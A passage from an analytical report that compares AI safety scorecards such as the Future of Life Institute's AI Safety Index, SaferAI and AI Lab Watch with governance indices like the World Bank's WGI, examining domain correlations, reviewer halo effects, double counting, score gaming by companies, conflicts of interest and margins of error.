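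For similar reasons, the World Bank excludes indices such as the Corruption Perceptions Index, which are compiled from other governance indicators. Its 2025 rules call this criterion originality. The criterion largely formalises an old practice, since Kaufmann and Kraay already excluded expert assessments that drew explicitly on existing sources.

If an index gives equal weight to sources A, B and C, each counts for a third. If its compilers then add a fourth source that is the average of A and B, each of the four counts for a quarter. The new source's quarter is split between A and B, so they now count for three eighths each and C for only a quarter, although the new source adds no information. With the WGI's precision weights, C could lose even more weight, because the new source would agree closely with A and B.

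The AI Safety Index publishes an overall score, although it too has shared inputs. If the six domain grades reflect a single quality, the overall score is easier to defend because averaging loses little, but the separate grades give readers much less detail than they appear to. If the domains measure different things, the separate grades are valuable and the overall score hides the differences.

### How closely the AI Safety Index's domains agree

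The correlations below were calculated for this report from the July 2026 letter grades of the nine developers, converted to grade points.

| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | 0.60 | | | | |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.95 | 0.70 | | | |
| Existential Safety | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | | |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.89 | |
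| Information Sharing | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Ten of the 15 correlations lie between 0.85 and 0.97. The other five range from 0.60 to 0.79, and all involve Current Harms. In a principal components analysis, a single component accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in the six sets of grades. By Langbein and Knack's reasoning, the index would have roughly one dimension.

Current Harms is also the domain that draws most on outside benchmarks. A reviewer's opinion of a company cannot change a benchmark result, though it can change how much weight the reviewer gives that result. A halo effect would therefore produce lower correlations for this domain than for the others. Lower correlations would also arise if a company's governance were less closely related to its models' behaviour than to its safety framework.

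Nine developers are too few to show which of these explanations is right. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the 90 percent intervals for correlations of 0.60 and 0.85 would overlap considerably: 0.02 to 0.88 for the first and 0.53 to 0.96 for the second. The developers are not a random sample, because the Future of Life Institute chose them mostly for the strength of their models.

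The lower correlations between Current Harms and the other domains come from two companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Without them, the correlations rise to between 0.84 and 0.96, about as high as those among the other domains. Both companies got a C− in Current Harms and mostly Ds and Fs elsewhere, a gap that may have more to do with missing documents than with reviewers' impressions. For the other seven companies, grades in Current Harms, the domain with the most benchmark evidence, closely track grades in the domains that depend on documents. This is mild evidence against a halo effect as the main cause of the correlations.

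Leaving out the top three has the opposite effect. Among the remaining six developers, the correlations between Current Harms and the other domains range from −0.33 to 0.28. Existential Safety is excluded because all six failed it. The other four domains still correlate with each other at 0.68 to 0.98. But with six cases, a correlation stronger than 0.73 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, and several of these grades differ by only a step or two.

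A company's separate grades could have a real common cause, such as a large safety team that can test models, write a framework, publish research and answer questionnaires. Money alone does not explain the grades, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic and has a much lower overall score. If a halo effect influences reviewers, it more likely comes from a company's reputation for taking safety seriously than from its wealth.

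The condition for that kind of halo effect is probably met, because the reviewers are specialists who knew most of these companies before grading them, and the grading sheets identify each company. But their judgements of a company still vary by topic. They put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in Risk Assessment, and they criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and for weakening its commitment to pause development. They gave Meta a C− for its safety framework and a D− for Current Harms.

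The institute could measure part of any halo from grades it already has. Suppose one reviewer's grades for Governance and Accountability correlate at 0.95 with that reviewer's own grades for Information Sharing, but at only 0.80 with other reviewers' grades for it. A common cause would affect both figures, so the difference would suggest that individual reviewers carry an impression of a developer from one domain to the next. A strict reviewer would not distort this test, because strictness lowers all nine developers' grades together.

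A reputation that the whole panel believes in would raise both figures and go undetected. To detect its effect, the institute would have to hide the companies' names, which is hard because a specialist can recognise a safety framework from its wording. It could at least hide the names on benchmark results and short factual summaries.

Stanford's transparency index leaves less room for a halo effect because it uses yes-or-no indicators. AI Lab Watch leaves more, since one person scored all seven domains and any impression he had of a developer could affect every score.

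### Evidence that counts more than once

The Future of Life Institute credits several outside organisations with material for the index:

| Domain | Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | SaferAI | The set of indicators and much of the underlying evidence |
| Existential Safety | AI Lab Watch | A record of published technical safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders who report risks | Support for research on the quality of whistleblowing policies |
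| Current Harms | Stanford University, the TrustLLM project and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation | Benchmark results |

Using specialists' work is sensible, and the institute added research published after AI Lab Watch's last update and research by developers that AI Lab Watch never covered.

These contributions matter most to someone who compares scorecards. A journalist who averaged SaferAI's rating of a framework with the AI Safety Index's grade would count some of the same evidence twice. The World Bank's originality rule is meant to prevent this kind of double counting. Shared evidence cannot explain disagreements between the scorecards.

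Overlap between the institute's own indicators is more relevant to why grades in different domains agree than the contributors are, since each contributor supplies a different domain. A serious incident can affect three domains. Current Harms covers the incident and the company's response, Information Sharing covers whether the company reports such incidents to governments, and the risk governance indicator in Safety Frameworks includes openness about incidents. Publishing a safety framework helps a developer throughout Safety Frameworks and also fulfils one of the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Information Sharing tracks.

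Some of this overlap is reasonable, since an incident and the failure to report it are different faults. But reviewers who grade both domains read about the same event twice, and one mistaken news report could lower both grades. The summaries of Chinese regulation have a similar effect. A reviewer who thinks Chinese law deserves little credit may lower all three Chinese developers' grades across the index.

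The institute could list the facts that appear under more than one indicator and ask reviewers where they counted each one. Its staff could then recalculate the grades with each fact counted once.

### How many independent judgements a panel provides

Seven reviewers provide seven independent judgements only if their errors are unrelated. If n reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent reviewers:

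n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer has an error variance of 1, the average of n reviewers has a variance of [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. With m independent reviewers, it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives m.

For seven reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75, so the whole panel would be less accurate than two reviewers working independently. The table gives other cases.

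| Correlation between reviewers' errors | 3 reviewers | 7 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each added reviewer helps less than the last, because a group of reviewers can never be worth more than 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth less than two independent ones. At a correlation of 1, any number of reviewers is worth only one. Kaufmann and Kraay describe this extreme for the WGI, where a source that copies another adds nothing.

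Nobody knows r for the panel. The correlations between domains in the earlier table reflect both errors and real differences between developers, so they are not estimates of r. Estimating it would require comparing the panel with outside reviewers who collect their own evidence.

Tarverdi and Magnusson (2020), in *Measuring governance*, recalculated the WGI with a model that lets errors be related within clusters of sources. The difference between their estimates and the official ones was statistically significant, which suggests that assuming independent errors affects the scores, though not necessarily by much.

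### Who sits on the panel

The reviewers may also make the same errors because they hold the same view of AI. Several of the seven are known for their concern about its dangers. David Krueger of the University of Montreal works on existential risk and initiated a well-known public statement about it. Stuart Russell directs a centre for making AI compatible with human interests. Yi Zeng leads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

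The other three are Robert Trager, who studies international governance; Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who works on making machine learning reliable; and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who studies ecological risk and responsible AI. Krueger and Maharaj both belong to Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. The panelists come from four countries and several disciplines, but the institute's short biographies describe none of them as known for arguing that fears of extreme risk are exaggerated.

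The case for this panel is that grading requires expertise. To grade Risk Assessment, a reviewer has to judge whether a developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and few people outside the field can do that. Many of the people who can do it work for the developers, and the institute wanted reviewers without conflicts of interest. Concern about a danger also doesn't in itself make a reviewer's judgment wrong, just as worrying about fire doesn't make a building inspector's work worthless.

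The comparison with inspectors is imperfect because how buildings burn is well documented, while experts still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. A panel that overestimated the danger would probably set its standards too high in Existential Safety. That would lower every developer's grade but would not by itself change their order, so the letter grades are more exposed to this bias than the ranking is.

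The order could change if reviewers gave companies credit for sharing the reviewers' concerns. The institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced models. A reviewer who finds this irresponsible may judge Mistral more harshly on user privacy or whistleblowing, where the leaders' opinions about extreme risk should not matter. But the panel does not seem easily swayed by what companies say. It called the industry's attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate", gave Anthropic a D+ in that area, and criticised companies whose public statements differ from their conduct.

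The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements and says it wants more varied expertise. The formula above shows how much less reliable individual members of a more varied panel could be without making the average grade less accurate. Suppose each current reviewer has an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A more varied panel of seven, with a correlation of 0.2, would be just as accurate even if each member's error variance were 1.8.

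These numbers are invented, and a varied panel could do worse if its new members did not understand the evidence. It would be safer to add two or three people who know the technology but see the risks differently, such as safety engineers from aviation or medicine, or machine learning researchers who doubt that extreme risks are close. If their grades for governance and privacy matched the current panel's, there would be much less reason to suspect that a shared concern drives the results. If they ranked the developers differently, readers would need to see both sets of grades.

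## What the scorecards measure and why they disagree

Reviewers can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, Thomas (2010) questioned the construct validity of the WGI, asking whether their users were relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data". Poor data measure the right thing inaccurately, while wrong data measure something else, a problem that averaging more of the same data does not fix.

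### Thomas's argument

*Is Good Governance Good for Development?* (2012), a United Nations volume, summarises her reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Qualities such as the rule of law are constructs, abstract ideas that nobody can observe directly.
2. A proposed measure of a construct is therefore a hypothesis, and its makers should test it before anyone uses it.
3. The test has two parts. The measure must match a clear theoretical definition (content validity). It must also correlate with the things that theory links to the construct (convergent validity) and not with the things that theory separates from it (discriminant validity).
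4. The WGI's definitions are too vague to pass the first part, and some may be meaningless.
5. The WGI's makers have offered no evidence on the second part.
6. Nobody therefore knows whether the WGI measure what their names suggest.

Thomas also objected that the WGI's makers had changed definitions over the years but kept the old names, so that one series of scores might describe two different things. She found the role of perceptions confusing too, because some WGI definitions refer to perceptions of governance, while the statistical model treats perceptions as noisy signals of governance itself. The two can differ a good deal, just as people's sense of how much crime there is can differ from the crime rate.

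### The reply, and which premises survive

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, argued mainly that construct validity is not a useful test and that Thomas had not shown that failing it did any practical harm.

They argued that scholars have never agreed on what governance means, so waiting for agreement would make it impossible to measure. They said anyone with a better definition could build a rival index and show that its results differed. They also thought that Control of Corruption, at least, rests on an accepted definition, the use of public office for private gain.

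They attacked the second part of the test with a deliberately silly theory, that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Australia and Austria seem to support it, as do Zambia and Zimbabwe. Control of Corruption has a correlation of only −0.06 with alphabetical order, so by this theory it fails as a measure of corruption. The World Bank's three-letter country codes, ranked alphabetically, have a correlation of 0.85 and would pass easily. The same problem arises with serious theories. A researcher who believes that corruption holds back development would choose the corruption measure that tracks income most closely, and would then "discover" that corruption and income are related.

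The example shows what goes wrong when people choose a measure using the theory they want to test, but it doesn't show that all such checks are circular. Makers of thermometers check them against melting ice and boiling water, and scientists then use them to test theories about other things. Similarly, a researcher could check a corruption measure against audits of public contracts and then use it to study growth. Kaufmann and colleagues relied on similar checks themselves when they responded to other critics who accused business surveys of bias. They pointed out that the surveys correlate with other kinds of sources, which is convergent validity under another name.

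Thomas's account of how to test a measure holds up, although the test works only with relationships that are already well established. Her claim that the WGI's makers had no evidence at all is too strong. Her complaint about definitions applies much better to Rule of Law, which covers contracts, police, courts and crime, than to Control of Corruption. The reply doesn't address her point that definitions changed while the indicators' names stayed the same. The evidence is weakest on discriminant validity, since Langbein and Knack found little sign that the six dimensions measure different things.

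Kaufmann and colleagues make a stronger case that the choice of definition does little practical harm. Almost all the data were public, and Thomas had worked on her critique for three years without testing whether other definitions would change the scores. The World Bank removed 27 political indicators in 2025 and the scores barely changed, which also supports their case. Since measures of governance tend to rise and fall together, a country's score may depend little on the exact definition.

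This suggests that the criticism should apply to AI scorecards under two conditions. There must be a gap between the evidence compilers collect and the quality they say they measure, and the results must change when someone defines that quality differently. Thomas did not show that the WGI meet the second condition. For AI developers, that condition is fairly easy to check using the published scorecards.

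### Perceptions and performance

Kurtz and Schrank (2007) made a related criticism in *Growth and Governance*, arguing that the leading measures of governance rely on biased perceptions and unrepresentative samples, and that they conflate good administration with particular economic policies. A survey of firms cannot reach a company that bad government drove out of business. An executive who dislikes regulation may describe a lightly regulated country as well governed, even if its inspectors are incompetent.

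They also reported that Government Effectiveness scores were higher where the economy had grown quickly in the previous two years, after allowing for income, education and population, which suggested a halo effect. In *Growth and Governance: A Reply*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006) repeated this analysis for all six dimensions and seven years, and found a significant positive link between recent growth and governance in 32 of the 42 cases. They then switched to the logarithm of income, which is standard practice, and to an education measure that raised the number of countries from about 100 to about 150. With these changes, the link was significant and positive in only six cases, and significant and negative in seven.

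Even taking the original analysis at face value, they estimated that recent growth accounted for between 1.6 and 5.6 percent of the variation in Government Effectiveness. This rules out short-term growth as a major source of error, but a country's lasting reputation could still be one.

Their answer on business bias is less complete. They found that a survey of executives on Government Effectiveness had a correlation of 0.7 with Afrobarometer's interviews of citizens across 23 African countries, but only 0.43 with one other survey of firms, so executives don't seem to share a single view. But a correlation of 0.7 means that the two sources share only about half their variance, so executives and citizens could still want different things from a government. The correlations also don't show whether raters confuse good administration with policies they like. That part of the criticism matters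 most for the AI Safety Index, which openly gives marks for some political positions.

### Six kinds of evidence

The Future of Life Institute says its index assesses how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI. The rough sorting below groups the 37 indicators by the kind of evidence involved. It is based on the institute's definitions of the indicators but is not the institute's own. The shares assume that every indicator counts equally within its domain, but reviewers choose their own weights.

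| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Share of overall score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed practice | 13 | 38.0% | Outside testing before release; watermarking; safety research |
| Written commitments | 9 | 32.5% | Safety frameworks; quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Disclosure | 7 | 15.3% | Publishing system prompts; answering the survey |
| Model behaviour on benchmarks | 4 | 7.4% | Stanford's safety benchmarks |
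| Political positions | 3 | 5.0% | Conduct towards proposed laws; endorsing the superintelligence statement |
| Harm record | 1 | 1.9% | Major incidents and the company's response |

Some of these placements are debatable. Military use of AI is counted here as practice, but it also involves policies. A company's legal structure is counted as a written commitment, but it can bind the company's directors. Companies often report the "observed" practices themselves.

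However one reasonably sorts the indicators, though, only about a tenth of the index covers what models do and what harm they cause. The rest concerns the companies. This fits the institute's stated aim, because whether a company has an accident depends partly on luck, not only on how careful it is. But a casual reader is likely to take a "safety" grade as a guide to which company's chatbot is least likely to hurt someone.

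Bersch and Botero (2014), in *Measuring Governance: Implications of Conceptual Choices*, criticise governance indices for mixing causes, characteristics and consequences. The AI Safety Index mixes them too. A whistleblowing policy may help cause safe development, thorough testing is a characteristic of it, and a lack of serious incidents is a consequence. Averaging all three hides the cases that would show whether the policies work, namely those where a company has the policies but still has serious incidents.

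Benchmarks and harm records both concern outcomes, but they can support opposite conclusions about a company. Although OpenAI has some of the best benchmark results in the index, it got a C in Current Harms, where reviewers also weighed a lawsuit over a user's suicide. One reviewer regarded passing the benchmarks as only "basic functionality". The Future of Life Institute advises readers to treat the benchmarks as a minimum, and says that the Current Harms domain probably understates the extent of harm.

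The political indicators raise Kurtz and Schrank's problem directly. One records whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Supporters of the ban will see an endorsement as strong evidence of responsibility, since the company would be accepting a limit on its own business, but people who think the ban would leave the field to less careful developers will think the company is getting credit for agreeing with the graders. Benchmark results cannot settle that dispute. Full marks on this indicator would add at most 0.07 to an overall score under equal weighting, so the effect on the ranking is small.

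### Good documents, poor follow-through

Suppose one developer earns a B (3.0) on its written commitments, disclosure and political positions, but a D (1.0) on its practices, benchmarks and harm record. A second developer has the opposite grades. With the shares in the table, the first scores 2.06, a C, and the second 1.94, a C−. Moving one governance indicator from commitments to practice would reverse the order. The two averages are nearly equal, although the difference between the companies would matter to anyone deciding which to trust.

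In a real but less extreme case, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the promised test results or a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Stelling and colleagues add that an earlier draft of xAI's framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

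SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so none of this counts in its ratings. xAI matched Google DeepMind on risk identification, at 22 percent, and risk analysis, at 21 percent. It fell behind mainly on risk treatment, where it scored 5 percent to Google DeepMind's 27. Stelling and colleagues say only independent auditing could show which companies keep their promises. Their study is also named after what it covers, safety frameworks, so readers have less reason to mistake the score for a general verdict on safety.

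The AI Safety Index has a broader name and broader evidence, and its reviewers can lower a document's score when the developer's conduct contradicts it, as they did with Meta's whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Yet by the sorting above, written commitments make up about a third of the index. Without new research, the institute could publish two averages for each developer, one for documents and one for conduct, so that readers could see the gap between them.

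### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards disagree most clearly about Meta. In 2025, AI Lab Watch put Meta far behind Google DeepMind, while SaferAI put it one point ahead. *AI Safety Policies*, an older exercise by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also scored Google DeepMind higher, based on policies that companies had published before Google DeepMind had a safety framework.

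| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 20% | 21% | Safety frameworks only |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | 20% | 5% | Testing, research, security and other practices |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | All six kinds of evidence |
| Leverhulme Centre | 75% | 48% | Published safety policies |

Each scorecard has its own standards, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows. A one-point lead for Meta is close to a tie, so the real disagreement is over whether the two companies are about equal or Google DeepMind is well ahead.

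Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how the harm would occur, which earned it the highest risk modelling score of the 12 developers. The framework also contains more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework more often uses phrases that leave the company free to decide later, and SaferAI marks these down. Google DeepMind does better on other scorecards partly because they also count safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues therefore consider the scorecards complementary.

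The AI Safety Index allows a partial test of this explanation, because its Safety Frameworks domain covers the same ground as SaferAI's study and uses SaferAI's indicators. If coverage were the whole explanation, Meta should score at least as high as Google DeepMind in that domain. Reviewers instead gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, a gap of about 0.3 grade points, compared with 0.69 overall. Google DeepMind's lead seems to shrink, but not disappear, when the evidence is limited to frameworks.

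Timing could explain the rest, since both companies updated their frameworks and the Future of Life Institute looked at later evidence. The institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. But Stelling and colleagues had already credited the company with covering manipulation, so not all of this was new to SaferAI.

The reviewers may also have judged the same text differently. They too praised Meta's threat modelling, but they objected that its framework was weak on chemical and biological risks and did not disclose its thresholds. They approved of how Google DeepMind tied its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 figures may no longer describe its view of either company.

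### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have faced the same problem for longer, because the firms that sell ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these raters on the 924 companies that all of them covered in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They agreed least about corporate governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies, which all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

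Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one rater covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- Measurement: both cover a topic but assess it differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- Weight: both cover a topic but give it different importance.

To separate these, they first sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate the weight each rater gave each category. The estimated weights explained between 79 and 99 percent of the variation in the overall ratings. With category scores and weights for every rater, they could calculate how much each source contributed to the gap between two ratings.

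Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for only 6 percent. The raters' weights differed a great deal, but this had little effect on the ratings. One rater, KLD, gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. In some pairs of raters, the share for weights was negative, as low as −10 percent, which means that the different weights partly cancelled out other disagreements.

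The line between scope and measurement depends on how finely the indicators are sorted. If staff turnover and court cases were separate categories, the difference between a rater that uses one and a rater that uses the other would count as scope. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Either way, weights would explain little. A second set of categories, from an accounting standards body, and data from 2017 gave similar results.

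Part of the measurement disagreement also came from a "rater effect", in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. After Berg and colleagues controlled for the company and the category, this effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores. Because it comes from hundreds of companies and several raters, this is better evidence of a halo effect than anything available for the AI scorecards. The effect could also arise from how a rating firm divides its work, for example if one analyst assesses a company in every category.

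If AI scorecards behave similarly, their weights explain little of their disagreement. Two scorecards that agreed to count testing for 25 percent and governance for 15 would still differ almost as much as before, because their raters would still use different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. AI Lab Watch fits this prediction, since giving its seven domains equal weight leaves Meta near the bottom.

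The shares of disagreement that come from scope and measurement probably differ, however. The 38 percent for scope is an average over 15 pairs of raters. In the five pairs that include MSCI, whose ratings leave out many of the categories, scope accounts for 59 to 81 percent. SaferAI's study is similarly narrow, because it covers only frameworks. Its disagreement with a broad scorecard should therefore come mostly from scope, as Stelling and colleagues report.

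The exception to the rule about weights is that they can easily decide the order of two developers that are nearly tied. SaferAI puts Meta ahead in three of its four domains but Google DeepMind seven points ahead in risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for more than about 34 percent of the total, instead of 25, and the other domains shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead. An order that such a small change in weights can reverse is not very important.

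For the five developers whose frameworks both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index rate, SaferAI's overall scores correlate at 0.90 with the Index's Safety Frameworks grades. The ESG raters agreed with one another much less, but SaferAI and the Index share indicators and evidence, and five developers is a very small sample. A proper version of Berg and colleagues' analysis would need scores for each indicator, and the Index publishes only domain grades. SaferAI publishes all 780 of its scores, with reasons.

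### How developers could game the scores

Defenders of the WGI argue that perceptions are harder to game than documents. A government can pass an anti-corruption law within weeks to raise its score on an index that counts laws, but persuading thousands of firms that officials have stopped taking bribes takes longer. The argument is sound but limited, since a government with good publicists may influence foreign experts more easily than local firms.

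AI scorecards depend heavily on documents, so they are more exposed. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 percent, compared with 34 percent for Anthropic, the current leader, and a median of 18 percent. They present this as encouraging evidence that higher standards are feasible, but it also means a company could reach 51 percent by copying other companies' text. The researchers acknowledge that public ratings may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

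A company can easily change "we may consider" to "we will" in its framework, but breaking the firmer promise can lead to fines later. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. If regulators enforce it, empty promises become riskier and written commitments become better evidence of what a company will do. The law could also encourage vaguer language, since a company cannot easily violate a promise to "consider" something. In that case, SaferAI's practice of marking down discretionary wording would encourage companies to make firmer commitments than their lawyers would advise. For the largest developers, though, a $1 million fine is small.

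Other kinds of evidence are harder to manipulate, but developers can still train models to do well on a known benchmark. A record of harms is difficult to fake because much of the evidence comes from courts, journalists and the people harmed, but it is only one of the 37 indicators.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose ending the disagreements between ESG ratings by adopting a single standard. They argue that this would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage anyone from improving it. The same reasoning favours keeping several AI scorecards. A developer that rewrites its framework to raise its SaferAI score will gain little in AI Lab Watch unless it also changes its testing or research. Disagreement between scorecards is also useful because it can identify companies that do much better on documents than on practice, and these deserve a closer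 look.

### Independence from the developers

The organization that compiles a rating can distort it, just as companies and governments can. The World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how their rules treat companies, in 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. World Bank staff had changed the data, and outside investigators reported that senior officials had put pressure on staff over China's position. Using perceptions instead of legal data would not have prevented this, because staff can alter survey results just as easily. The WGI have some protection because they combine 35 sources, most of which the World Bank does not produce, and because outsiders can check most of the calculations.

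SaferAI has a milder potential conflict of interest. It helped G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, then ranked it third of 12 with a score of 24 percent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection. G42 scored 38 percent in risk governance, almost twice the median and second only to Anthropic's 49 percent.

This need not mean that SaferAI was lenient. Advice from specialists in risk management should improve a company's framework, and advice from its future graders should fit the framework to their criteria. Either effect would raise the score honestly, but the second would make it a poorer guide to how G42 manages risk. SaferAI publishes its quotations and reasons for every score, so someone with no connection to either organisation could regrade the G42 framework and compare the results.

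The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it has its own interest in two of the indicators. One gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement, which the institute organised, and the other gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. An advocacy group can grade companies fairly, and under equal weighting the two indicators together could add at most 0.14 to an overall score. But developers who dislike their grades can cite these indicators to dispute them. If the institute reported endorsements and survey responses beside the table instead of scoring them, the scorecard would lose almost no information about safety.

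Conflicts of interest can also affect the evidence behind the grades. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models. Skilled testers need to be paid, but one who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. In its latest survey, the institute therefore asks about each tester's financial and governance ties to the developer. Its reviewers can then give less credit for a test by a contractor who depends on the developer than for one by an outsider who is free to publish any findings.

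## Margins of error, ranks and changes between editions

SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index puts Z.ai one hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud. Readers need a margin of error to know whether such small gaps reflect real differences. The World Bank publishes one with every WGI score, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't do so for its index.

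### How the World Bank reports uncertainty

A WGI interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. For a country with nine fairly good sources, that is about ±0.38 on the model's scale. The World Bank converts both ends to the 0–100 scale. Suppose the imaginary worst and best countries that anchor this scale were at −3 and 3 in the model. A country at 0.6 would score 100 × (0.6 + 3)/6 = 60, and its interval would run from about 54 to 66.

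Jiang and colleagues report that just over 60 percent of country pairs differed significantly in 2024. The share ranged from 55 percent in Political Stability to 69 percent in Voice and Accountability and in Rule of Law. For the remaining pairs, the scores do not reliably show which country people consider better governed.

Changes within a country are harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024, 54 percent of scores rose and 46 percent fell, but only about 7 percent rose significantly and about 6 percent fell significantly. Significant declines were most common in Voice and Accountability, at around 12 percent of economies, and least common in Government Effectiveness, at about 0.5 percent.

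Jiang and colleagues count a change as significant only if the intervals for the two years do not overlap, which is a strict test. Two scores with intervals of ±0.38 must be 0.76 apart to pass, whereas a direct 90 percent test of the difference would require only √2 × 0.38, or 0.54. Errors that persist also cancel out when a country is compared with itself, so if a rating firm scored a country too high in both 2004 and 2024, its error barely affects the change. Some of the changes that failed the test are therefore probably real. Few of those that passed are likely to be due to chance, since at most about 1 percent of scores would pass in each direction if nothing had changed and the errors were independent.

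### Why ranks are less certain than scores

Small errors and changes to the weights both change countries' ranks most in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. If 200 countries' scores follow a bell curve, an interval of ±0.38 around the average score contains about 60 countries. The same interval around a score two standard deviations above the average contains about nine.

Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2012), in *The tyranny of international index rankings*, measured this problem in three other indices: the Human Development Index, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, and the World Bank's *Doing Business*. They objected only to publishing one number per country without its uncertainty, not to the choice of indicators.

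In their 2009 working paper, Høyland, Moene and Willumsen set out a method that resembles the World Bank's model for the WGI, except that it allows related indicators, such as literacy and school enrolment, to share errors. A computer simulation then draws thousands of sets of scores consistent with the data. Ranking the countries in every set shows how far each country's position varies.

Høyland and colleagues found that more than 100 countries in the *Doing Business* rankings were almost impossible to tell apart. The World Bank had praised Georgia for aiming at the top 25 and reaching 18th place, but the 95 percent interval for Georgia's rank ran from 14th to 60th. Saudi Arabia ranked 23rd, with an interval from 18th to 74th. Only four economies (Singapore, New Zealand, the United States and Hong Kong) were almost certain to belong in the top ten.

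Many individual places in the Human Development Index were very uncertain. No country had more than a 75 percent chance of belonging in the top ten, and 31 countries had at least a 5 percent chance. The official order was still close to the best available guess, and had a correlation of 0.995 with the re-estimated ranking. According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, the research led the World Bank to present its international rankings with slightly less certainty.

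These intervals depend on treating disagreement between indicators as noise. Someone who defines human development as the average of health, schooling and income could reply that a rich country with low life expectancy has mixed results, but its score is not uncertain. Høyland and colleagues reject that definition because they see the indicators as signs of something broader.

The reply is stronger when applied to the AI Safety Index. If a developer has good governance and a poor record on current harms, the difference between its grades in those domains reflects uneven performance rather than measurement error. Disagreement between reviewers about the same developer in the same domain is a better indication of the index's uncertainty.

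### What margins the AI Safety Index might have

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives overall scores to two decimal places, although averaging the domain letter grades reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, each overall score would be an average of 42 grades. If one reviewer changed one of Z.ai's grades from an F to a D−, its overall score would move by 0.7/42, or about 0.017, which is more than its lead over Alibaba Cloud.

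Margins for the other gaps depend on how much the reviewers disagree. The table assumes two levels of disagreement, expressed as the standard deviation of the reviewers' grades for one developer in one domain. It leaves out a reviewer's general strictness, which lowers every developer's grades equally. The table also assumes seven reviewers per domain and independent errors.

| | Reviewers differ by a third of a grade (0.33) | Reviewers differ by a whole grade (1.0) |
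|---|---|---|
| 90 percent margin for a domain score | ±0.21 | ±0.62 |
| 90 percent margin for an overall score | ±0.08 | ±0.25 |
| Smallest significant gap between two overall scores | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The gaps between neighbours in the July 2026 ranking compare with these thresholds as follows:

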